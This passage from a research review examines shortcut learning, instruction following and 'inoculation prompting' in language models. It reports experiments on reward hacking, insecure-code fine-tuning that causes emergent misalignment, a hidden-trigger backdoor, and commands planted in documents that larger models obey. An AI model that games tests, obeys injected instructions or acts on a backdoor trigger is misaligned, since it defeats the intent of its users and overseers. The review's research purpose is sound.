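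Kavumba and colleagues also found that the prompted model scored 69.5% on MNLI pairs with a hypothesis cue and 38.6% on pairs without one. They sorted the pairs by whether most of their hypothesis-only models had classified them correctly. If those models had seen the premise too, the pairs "without a cue" are just the tenth of MNLI that a classifier given both sentences gets wrong, and almost any model would do badly on them. The results on HANS, SNLI and COPA don't use these MNLI scores.

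The matching comparison on SNLI, 82.2% with a cue and 67.1% without, is sounder. Still, 67.1% is twice the chance level, and pairs without a cue may be harder for other reasons. Models also don't always use the cues available to them, as the title of the *Partial-input baselines* paper suggests. RoBERTa was generally more confident in the right label when it saw both sentences, so it was using the premise.

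### Why Webson and Pavlick saw better transfer

Webson and Pavlick cite reasonably good HANS results, which are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 7.4% on half of the test. The results come from ALBERT fine-tuned on a few RTE examples. Instructive and irrelevant templates gave similar results. Misleading templates did worse, especially on pairs with full word overlap but no entailment. Two of their five moderately misleading templates are questions about whether the sentences share words, and a model that followed those templates would wrongly predict entailment for such pairs.

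Different training data may explain much of the conflict. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven left-to-right models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on either MNLI or RTE. Their template added only a question mark and used "yes" and "no" as target words. They tested the models on the word-overlap part of HANS. For the smallest models, as for Utama and colleagues' RoBERTa, more data raised accuracy on the training task but not on HANS. The larger models improved on both. Training on RTE also transferred better to HANS than training on MNLI, with good results from 1.3 billion parameters upwards.

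ALBERT is a small model, so size can't explain its transfer, but training on RTE might. It is not clear why training on RTE would lead to better transfer than training on MNLI. RTE is much smaller, and experts annotated it, so it may contain different cues.

Mosbach and colleagues got their most favourable results by choosing the checkpoint with the best HANS score, so those results should be discounted somewhat. When they chose checkpoints by accuracy on the training task, as a developer unaware of the cue would have to, only the largest models did well. With 16 RTE examples, the 13-billion-parameter model then averaged about 14 points more on HANS than the smallest model, and with 16 MNLI examples about 11 points more. Fifty HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, so a developer who suspects a particular cue can check for it with little data.

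Other evidence on size is mixed. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar found that larger models were much less likely to adopt the overlap cue, and traced the difference to pretraining. They also found that models stopped using the cue with longer training, which Utama and colleagues did not see. Bandel and colleagues trained on whole datasets, which contain at least some counterexamples. By contrast, *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites work by Si and colleagues in which GPT-3 and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI, did about equally well on HANS.

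### Shortcut tests on large models

Most shortcut tests on large models do not change the model's weights, so they can show whether a model is able to judge entailment without cues, but not how prompt-based fine-tuning would change the model.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave eight large language models NLI pairs with some of the words missing. A model that relies on a word such as "not" in the hypothesis should cope well when the nouns disappear and badly when the small grammatical words do. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model retains:

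$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

where $s$ is the score and $c$ the chance level. With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 73% retains 70%. Damaged input also pushed some models towards one answer. One of them, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave the same label to 96% of MNLI pairs once the nouns were gone. Where they had the models' answer scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score. The same correction would help to show whether Utama and colleagues' fine-tuned model had lost its knowledge or merely leaned towards "yes".

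MNLI might have been in the models' pretraining data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under rules that excluded the best-known cues. The table shows the range across all eight models, except in the last row, which covers seven.

| Test | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the cues |
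|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Retained without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Retained with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model handled missing nouns better when the pair had MNLI's cues, and every model tested lost that advantage when the grammatical words were removed. So all of them can use these cues. But they also scored at least 93% on intact pairs without the cues, which is higher than RoBERTa's results on HANS would suggest. A model guessing from fragments will use whatever is left, and this doesn't show that it depends on the same words when it has the whole sentence.

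The new pairs are easy, partly because the team kept only those where human volunteers agreed with the intended label. They also target cues in the hypothesis rather than word overlap, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave as a possible explanation for some of their results on MNLI itself.

Recent models can still learn shortcuts in training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search the web and when to run code. The experimenters planted a marker such as "[WEB_INDEX_742]" in the factual training questions. When the marker later appeared in maths problems, the measure of needless searches rose by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another. A matching code marker, planted in the maths training questions, had almost no effect on one factual test set and raised needless code use by at most 3.8 on the other. The imbalance in the training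 data was the same in both cases, so a cue's correlation with the right action doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns it.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading correlations in training text lead models to generate false statements confidently and consistently, and that these errors persist in larger models.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) broadly compares large models on HANS itself, though those models are now old. With no examples, GPT-4 scored 100% on misleading word-overlap pairs, 73.5% when the hypothesis was a stretch of the premise and 80.0% when it was a clause. It handled negation less well, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added a truism such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses. Some of that drop probably comes from the oddness of the sentences, since adding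 phrases such as "and red is red" also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%.

Adding three MNLI examples to the input had an effect much like fine-tuning on MNLI. On word-overlap pairs, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 93.3% where the cue helps but fell from 83.8% to 38.7% where it misleads, lowering its average by almost 11 points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on the misleading pairs, but its overall accuracy had already been near chance, and the examples mostly made it answer "entailment" more often. When the examples included written-out reasoning and the models had to reason before answering, GPT-3.5 scored 75.3% on the misleading pairs and Llama 2 scored 66.2%.

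## Do instruction-trained models follow what the prompt says?

People mostly give instruction-trained models a request with no labelled examples, so the wording has to identify the task. Without examples, T0++ did best with correct instructions, though it also did suspiciously well with some wrong ones. GPT-4 usually did what misleading templates asked in the 2023 study that also tested people. Later experiments have tested more models with harder instructions, including ones that ask for the opposite of the usual task.

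### Negated prompts and missing definitions

If a model follows its instruction, changing "correct" to "incorrect" should reverse its answer. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested this on 300 items from each of nine datasets covering commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and question answering. They gave each model every item twice, once asking for the correct answer or an appropriate ending, and once with that request negated. They tested GPT-3 in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's OPT family, T0, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Larger models did worse on the negated prompts, and GPT-3's average over both kinds of prompt stayed near 50% at every size.

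Simple arithmetic accounts for both results. Suppose a model ignores the negation and picks the option it would have picked anyway. If that option is right for a share $a$ of the items, the model scores $a$ on the original prompts and $1-a$ on the negated ones, where any wrong option counts as a success. Its average is

$$\frac{a + (1 - a)}{2} = 50\%$$

however good it is at the task. So the falling scores don't mean that larger models were worse at reading negation. They ignored it much as the small ones did, and because they knew more of the answers, ignoring it cost them more.

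Three 13-year-olds who took part of the test beat the best method by 31.3 points on this average. Fine-tuning small OPT models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered them on the originals, so the average again stayed near 50%. The training data contained only negated prompts, so a model could fit it by always choosing a wrong option.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions used in training. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from the second version of Natural-Instructions and tested it on 119 others. In one condition, they cut each task definition down to a list of the permitted labels, or removed the definition if the task had free-text answers. This model did almost as well as one trained on full definitions. In another condition, they kept the definitions but gave the solved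 examples wrong answers in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, this made hardly any difference either.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from learning the answer format. Training on one item per task raised classification accuracy from 12.8% to 43%, but guessing at random among the permitted labels scored 42.6%. The same training raised the share of answers in a valid format from 27% to 97%. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

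These results show less than they first appear to about whether models read task definitions. The model trained on stripped definitions was also tested with them, but its input included two correctly solved examples that could identify the task. The experiment shows that a definition adds little when good examples are present. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Removing the definition at test time lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, even with a solved example in the input, so Alpaca was using the definition.

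*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on responses alone, without any instructions, still produces a model that follows instructions. Fine-tuning only on requests for a narrow type of text, such as poetry, also produces a model that will write a recipe when asked for one. Pretraining therefore seems to supply much of the link between an instruction and a suitable response. If so, Kung and Peng's experiment shows what fine-tuning adds to that link, but much less about how the finished model uses an instruction.

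### Asking for the opposite of the usual answer

Recent models do far better on negation. Farajidizaji and Raina asked Qwen3.5 models for a wrong option on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The average of the two scores, calculated as in Jang and colleagues' 2022 experiment, was 54% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 98% for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the 2022 experiment, which used an easier companion set, GPT-3 averaged near 50% with 175 billion parameters.

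Farajidizaji and Raina also asked the models to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to double the answer to an arithmetic problem. For each model, they took the items it answered correctly under the normal instruction and counted how often it gave the same answer under the altered one. The table shows this failure rate as a percentage, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Parameters | Social media posts | Film reviews | Financial news | MultiArith (arithmetic) |
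|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 89.8 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 29.5 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 20.0 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 2.7 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The smallest models classified sentiment well but nearly always ignored the request to reverse it. The arithmetic figures are harder to interpret, because any number other than the original answer counts as following the instruction, even if it isn't twice that answer. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 6% of the 180 MultiArith problems under the normal instruction, so its figure of 21.5% is based on roughly eleven problems. The largest model solved 97%, so its failure rate of 17.7% is more informative. It had to give only the final number, with its "thinking" mode switched off, and may have done better if it could have written down the original answer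 before doubling it.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference for the mid-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of a clear instruction to give the opposite label. Given the mean of 57.3%, the model must have failed at most about 6% of the time with one wording and at least 85% of the time with another. A model of this size can evidently follow the instruction, but whether it does depends on differences in phrasing that a person would barely notice.

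*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests larger models on a wider range of requests that go against habits from training. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, include requests for advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, for deliberately wrong answers, and for code without comments. Other language models graded the responses, and their grades agreed with expert-checked ones 98% of the time. The table gives some of the English scores as percentages.

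| Model | All eight types | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers | Instruction changed partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, high effort | 75.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 47.5 | 90.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 30.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 40.3 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 59.3 |
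| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, as the two versions of Qwen3-235B illustrate. But a low score doesn't always mean a model misread the request. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on deliberately wrong answers and 72% on code without comments, which looks more like a trained reluctance to state falsehoods than an inability to understand the request. The benchmark's designers also chose requests they expected to be difficult, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the models fail on ordinary requests. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

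### Familiar sentence structures

A model might also infer the task from the grammatical form of a prompt. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same order of parts of speech.

Shaib and colleagues studied the effect in a controlled setting by fine-tuning OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure. They then changed the words, the structure or both. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions.

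| Test sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Synonyms, same structure | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Antonyms, same structure | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Random words, same structure | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| Paraphrase, new structure | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Structure and wording from another type of fact | 42 | 51 | 40 |

Antonyms had almost no effect, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence asserted. Random words, however, lowered accuracy to 24% or less, so a familiar structure was enough to produce the trained answer only when the sentence still made some sense. The question about Paris "clouded" is therefore an unrepresentative example, at least for these models.

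The last row is less damaging than it looks. To remove other clues, Shaib and colleagues wrote every training sentence as a vague connection, such as one thing having "a fundamental association with" another. No word in such a sentence indicates whether the answer should be a country or a genre. Apart from the subject, only the sentence's structure and phrasing identified the type of fact, so the model had to learn that cue to do the task. When the test put a place name into the structure used for genres, the sentence no longer indicated that the answer should be a country. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on sentence structure, but ordinary training data usually gives it better information.

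Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using instructions from the FLAN training collection. They divided the prompts for each item into those that produced the right answer and those that didn't, then reworded both groups. When they substituted synonyms in the prompts for a dataset of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with the first group and 36% with the second. They interpret such gaps as evidence that models rely on familiar structures. However, the gap would appear even if structure had no effect, because a small change to a prompt is unlikely to change whether it works.

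Several scores in this part are multiples of one sixth or one eighth, which suggests they come from very few prompts. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on the FLAN data. They also tested no reasoning models.

On NLI prompts that had worked in their original form, GPT-4o scored 89% when random words or antonyms replaced the instruction's wording, but only 44% with synonyms and 33% with a paraphrase. The high scores are consistent with GPT-4o treating entailment as the default task when given two texts and a set of labels, as the crowdworkers did in 2023. The low scores are surprising because the instruction still made sense. The scoring searched the output for the label words, so perhaps the reworded instructions led GPT-4o to give correct answers in other words.

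### Meaningless text and deleted text

A meaningless prompt can also improve results. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Adding lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin used as placeholder text, raised accuracy by 19.4 points over the model's default prompt. The lorem ipsum prompt also beat two other prompts from the research literature.

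As with the irrelevant prompts that Batorski and colleagues searched for, the model can infer the task from the problem itself, so this doesn't test whether it can do without a task description. The Latin placeholder text may also have helped mainly because it replaced a default prompt that suited the model badly. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen mathematics model did much better with the bare question than with a long conversation template. A comparison with the bare question would show how much the Latin contributed.

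A meaningful addition to the prompt had a similar effect on the same model. Starting the response with "Let's solve this using Python." raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The model already wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were more often correct. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had not learned to solve problems effectively in code. The sentence changed how both models responded, but whether it raised accuracy depended on what they had already learned.

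*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in training. Reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. It also raised the share of the model's answers that used code to more than 90%. Such rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. For the Qwen models, rewards that carried no information about the task could bring out a skill the models already had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined the baselines in several papers of this kind and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which is easy to do.

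In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested how much of a prompt they could delete while keeping a model's outputs the same. They started with a 1,749-character prompt that showed how to turn two programming requests into numbered constraints and a logical formula. Their algorithm deleted a piece, ran the model on two new pairs of requests, and kept the deletion only if both outputs still matched those from the full prompt. It then tried smaller pieces until it could delete nothing more. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it removed up to 87.3%, leaving about 29 tokens.

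The remaining text was mostly labels, constraints and parts of the formulas. Explanations of how one request related to the next were removed first. The models may have matched a format and ignored the prose, or they may not have needed the explanations because the prompt was highly repetitive. Its two example requests were nearly identical, and the notation showed most of what the explanations described. A person could probably also reconstruct the task from a fraction of the text. Deleting a sentence can show that a model doesn't need it, but to find out whether the model uses the sentence when it is there, an experimenter would have to replace it with one with a different meaning.

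The outputs were also less stable than "fully preserving" them implies. The algorithm checked each deletion against the same two inputs, so the shortened prompt might fail on others. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times at the less random setting, four of the six models reproduced their original output every time. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 left out constraints, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral usually omitted one of the formulas. Some shortened prompts worked only on the model they came from. At the same setting, the prompt from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed on all five other models, as the fitted-pattern view predicts, but the prompt from Gemma 2 worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 96.7%.

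### What an instruction changes inside a model

Researchers can also look for an instruction's effect in a model's internal activity. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) used "function vectors", lists of numbers that can make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. Earlier work had extracted these vectors from prompts with solved examples. Davidson and colleagues also extracted them from short instructions, such as one to map a country to its capital.

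The method works with attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between positions in the text. It first records each head's average output $\bar{a}_h$ while the model successfully follows correct instructions for the task. It then replaces the instruction with uninformative text $\tilde{q}$, which makes the model likely to fail, and sets one head at a time to its recorded average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$ to the question $x$:

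$$\text{score}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde{q}, x;\, h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{q}, x)$$

The function vector is the sum of $\bar{a}_h$ over the 20 heads with the highest scores. The experimenters test it by giving the model a question without any instruction and adding the vector about a third of the way through the network.

This experiment closely resembles Webson and Pavlick's because it uses uninformative text. Davidson and colleagues used ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, token sequences generated by the model, and instructions for other tasks, all matched to the real instruction in probability. The heads with high scores are therefore those whose activity under a correct instruction makes up for irrelevant or misleading text. In the best models, adding the vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 simple tasks. So a correct instruction has a task-specific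 internal effect that helps produce the answer.

Instructions and examples worked through mostly different attention heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Even 4 is more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Adding both the instruction and example vectors usually worked better than adding one. Part of this gain may come from adding a larger total vector, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases.

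Instruction vectors also worked better in models with instruction training. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences strengthened them, while the final round of reinforcement learning made little difference. In several cases, a vector from a fine-tuned model worked almost as well in its pretrained base model. This agrees with Hewitt's finding that much of the necessary ability comes from pretraining, and suggests that fine-tuning teaches the model to use that ability when given an instruction.

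These vectors are consistent with more than one account of what instructions do. A model has seen the task of naming a capital city many times, so the instruction could work by triggering a skill the model already has. Davidson and colleagues used only tasks the models could already perform, took the five most effective instructions for each, and left out some classification tasks with unclear answer formats. They also note that a shared representation of the task may exist in a form their method can't detect.

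### Where instruction following stands in 2026

Matching inputs to familiar tasks no longer explains what large models do. A model that chose its task by how the input looks would do the usual task for a multiple-choice question or a film review, whatever the instruction said. The smallest Qwen3.5 model behaves much like this, but in the sentiment tests the largest gives the opposite answer on request more than 90% of the time. Large models also follow instructions that change partway through a long exchange, and they can't have seen that exact combination before. OpenAI's Astra did much worse at operating devices when its instructions omitted details, so it had been using those details.

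*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) finds that models that can satisfy single constraints still fail when a request combines many. Some other failures now come from following an instruction too readily. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), models answered questions about a document so that a model could later learn from the answers. The experimenters planted commands in the document that conflicted with this task. For one type of command, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model obeyed the document 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74% and the 32-billion model 95%. The smallest model mostly stuck to its task because it couldn't carry out the planted command. Larger models understood the command well enough to obey it, but didn't treat it as part of the text they were working on.

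Models have difficulty distinguishing instructions from text they are meant to process, even when the prompt labels its parts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs an instruction from the system's operator with one from the user, each telling the model to transform the message that contains the other. The operator's instruction should take priority, so the model should treat the user's instruction as plain text and transform it. The latest small models still have difficulty with this unless they are trained for it.

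A model that notices a conflict won't necessarily mention it either. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) instructed models to adopt two incompatible personas. When the experimenters asked whether the personas were compatible, 96% of responses raised the conflict in some form, and a third of all responses called the personas incompatible outright. On ordinary tasks, 7% of responses stated the incompatibility, 43% mentioned some tension and 50% gave no sign of it. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised the conflict in nearly every direct check but rarely mentioned it during ordinary tasks.

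## Does the wording of a training prompt change what the model generalises?

Webson and Pavlick measured how fast models learned a task, and they tested each fine-tuned model under the template it had trained with. On that measure, an irrelevant sentence usually did about as well as an instruction. Webson and Pavlick suggest that the meaning of a prompt might still matter "by affecting the models' inductive biases", which are their tendencies to prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples equally well.

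Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two copies of a model on NLI pairs in which full word overlap always goes with entailment. The first copy's template includes a remark about zoning, and the second's includes a question about whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Both copies reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. The researcher then removes the added sentences and tests both copies on whether "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". The first copy gets this pair wrong because it has learned to answer "yes" whenever the words overlap. The second has learned to check for overlap when asked to, so without the question it uses what it learned about entailment in pretraining and answers "no". Training accuracy can't distinguish the two rules, because every training example included the added sentence.

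### Asking for a behaviour to keep it from spreading

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments of this kind under the name "inoculation prompting". They take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour, add an instruction asking for it, fine-tune a model on them, and test the model without the instruction. The aim is a model that doesn't show the behaviour unless asked.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers in Spanish, written in capitals. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated chat questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered the chat questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

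In the same experiment on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the test prompt made a large difference. After training with the Spanish instruction, the model gave capitalised English answers 35% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant" and 75% of the time when the prompt also included "Be concise". After ordinary training, the figures were 1% and 2%.

Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Starting each training example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this general misbehaviour on three datasets. These covered insecure code, reward hacking (satisfying a test's literal requirements but not its purpose), and harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow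 behaviour when the prefix was removed, so they had learned from the data.

### Descriptive and irrelevant prefixes

A model might respond in the same way to any unusual sentence, so these results alone don't show that the meaning of the prefix matters. To test this, Tan's team tried prefixes that did not describe the unwanted behaviour, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Webson and Pavlick similarly compared instructive and irrelevant templates, but measured a different outcome.

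| Training data and model | Descriptive prefix | Control prefix | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 (Tan and colleagues) | the model's code often has a subtle error | users often ask the model for code | did not prevent misalignment |
| Code that passes only the visible test, Qwen 2 7B (Wichers and colleagues) | the code only has to pass the test | do not use C# | much worse |
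| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B (Wichers and colleagues) | reviews about ambiance have higher scores | reviews about shoe size have higher scores | much worse |
| Maths answers that always agree with the user, Gemma 2B (Wichers and colleagues) | behave as if the user's solution is correct | answer in English | poor |
| Abusive replies from Reddit, Qwen 2 7B (Wichers and colleagues) | write a very mean reply | write an English reply | worse |

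Some of the controls match the descriptive prefixes closely. The two prefixes for insecure code begin and end with the same sentences. One control in the test-passing experiment is worded almost the same as a descriptive prefix, except that the judge will check for Python 3 instead of whether the test passes.

The restaurant experiment comes closest to Webson and Pavlick's suggestion, because it concerns a surface cue. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this, so a model that relied on the cue would do badly. The best prefix that described the cue recovered most of the accuracy lost to it. The prefix had to name the right cue, since naming food instead of ambiance worked much worse, even though food was also a category in the reviews.

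Tan and colleagues found similar selectivity with a hidden trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with a special string, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. A training prompt that called the model malicious and evil did little to stop the string from triggering broad misalignment. One that mentioned unusual behaviour in response to an unusual token worked well, although it didn't specify the token or the behaviour.

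The contrast with Webson and Pavlick's result suggests that whether a prompt's meaning matters depends partly on what an experimenter measures. A model can learn its training examples with either a descriptive or an irrelevant prefix, but the choice of prefix can still affect how it behaves once the prefix is removed. The models also differ, since GPT-4.1 follows instructions far better than ALBERT or T5. This difference can't fully explain the contrast, because descriptive prefixes also worked better than irrelevant ones on the Qwen 2 model, which had no instruction training. A cleaner comparison would measure both learning speed and later behaviour in the same models.

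The wording of a prefix matters as well as its meaning. In the maths experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made the prefix much less effective. A clearer example comes from another experiment, in which Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. A model fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10% before. A prefix about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude the prefix expressed.

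### Why a description might limit what a model learns

Both teams propose that a descriptive prefix makes the training answers less surprising. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training does less to make the model answer in Spanish in general.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version. Let $p_{\text{neutral}}$ be the original model's probability of a given answer under a neutral prompt, and let $p_{\text{instructed}}$ be its probability with the instruction added. The instruction's contribution is

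$$A = \log \frac{p_{\text{instructed}}}{p_{\text{neutral}}}$$

If the training data calls for probability $q$, then, apart from a scaling constant, the amount left to learn with the instruction is

$$\log \frac{q}{p_{\text{instructed}}} = \log \frac{q}{p_{\text{neutral}}} - A$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bad answer has a probability of 0.001 under a neutral prompt and 0.1 with the instruction, and that fitting the training data requires 0.2. Training then has to raise the answer's log-probability by $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ without the instruction, but only by $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ with it. An irrelevant sentence barely changes the starting probability, so training still has to supply nearly all of the 5.3.

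This account suggests how an instruction could have a lasting effect that doesn't show up in accuracy. With no examples, T0++ did much better with correct instructions than with irrelevant templates, but the gap had almost disappeared after 16 examples. Two models could reach the same accuracy but differ in how much their weights had to change.

Wichers and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how strongly each prefix brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Stronger prefixes generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57 for reward hacking in the Mixtral model, 0.57 for agreeing with the user, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. These correlations include neutral and irrelevant prefixes, so they partly reflect whether a prefix was relevant at all, rather than how strong the relevant ones were.

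The base version of Qwen 2 doesn't fit the pattern. No prefix made it hack tests before training, yet some prefixes inoculated it well. This result doesn't refute the explanation, because a prefix could make hacking a thousand times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a sample of answers. But it does mean counting bad answers before training is an unreliable way to choose a prefix.

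Another experiment by Tan and colleagues kept the words of the prefix fixed and changed what they implied to the model. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German under "You are Alice" and Spanish under "You are Bob", then trained it on more German answers. When those answers came with "You are a helpful assistant", the model started speaking German as Bob too, but when they came with "You are Alice", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob even when the German answers came with "You are Alice".

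Tan and colleagues conclude that a prefix can work through associations the model has already learned. But the first stage also taught the model to treat Alice and Bob as different contexts, which might have kept German from spreading even if Alice had no link to German. A better control would first train the model to associate Alice with a third language. In a related experiment, where Alice stood for capital letters, the prefix had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to capitalise.

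### A prefix as a switch

The formula measures how much a model has to learn, but not when it will use what it learns. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may learn the behaviour fully but show it only after that sentence. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation. Any fixed sentence could cause it, and both wanted and unwanted behaviours would be weaker without that sentence.

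They repeated seven set-ups based on the two 2025 papers, adding irrelevant prefixes such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They also replaced the single inoculation prefix with many rephrasings, often thousands, that keep its meaning without using a fixed string. The table shows how they graded the evidence for three effects.

| Training data | Irrelevant prefixes weakened some trait | Inoculation prefix weakened the wanted trait too | Rephrasing brought traits back |
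|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | no, the reverse | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Reward hacking in chat | moderate | strong | strong |
| Code that passes only the visible test | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Replies from Reddit | moderate | moderate | inconclusive |

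The rephrasing results are the hardest to explain by meaning alone. If the prefix's meaning kept the unwanted trait from spreading, rewording it should make little difference. For some pairs of styles, rephrasing restored the wanted trait and kept the unwanted one low, but in most cases the unwanted trait also returned. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection entirely. Riché and Warncke caution that varied wording may also interfere with genuine inoculation by making it harder for the model to link the prefix to the behaviour.

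Riché and Warncke found another problem with prefixes that ask for exactly what the training answers show. Such a prefix may leave the model with almost nothing to learn, which would suppress the wanted trait as well. This could explain the effect of Tan and colleagues' prefix about subtle errors in code. It is less likely to explain the effect of their "malicious, evil" prefix, since the models trained with it kept writing insecure code. However, a general prefix of this kind did not work on insecure code in Riché and Warncke's experiments, which used weaker models and only one training run per result.

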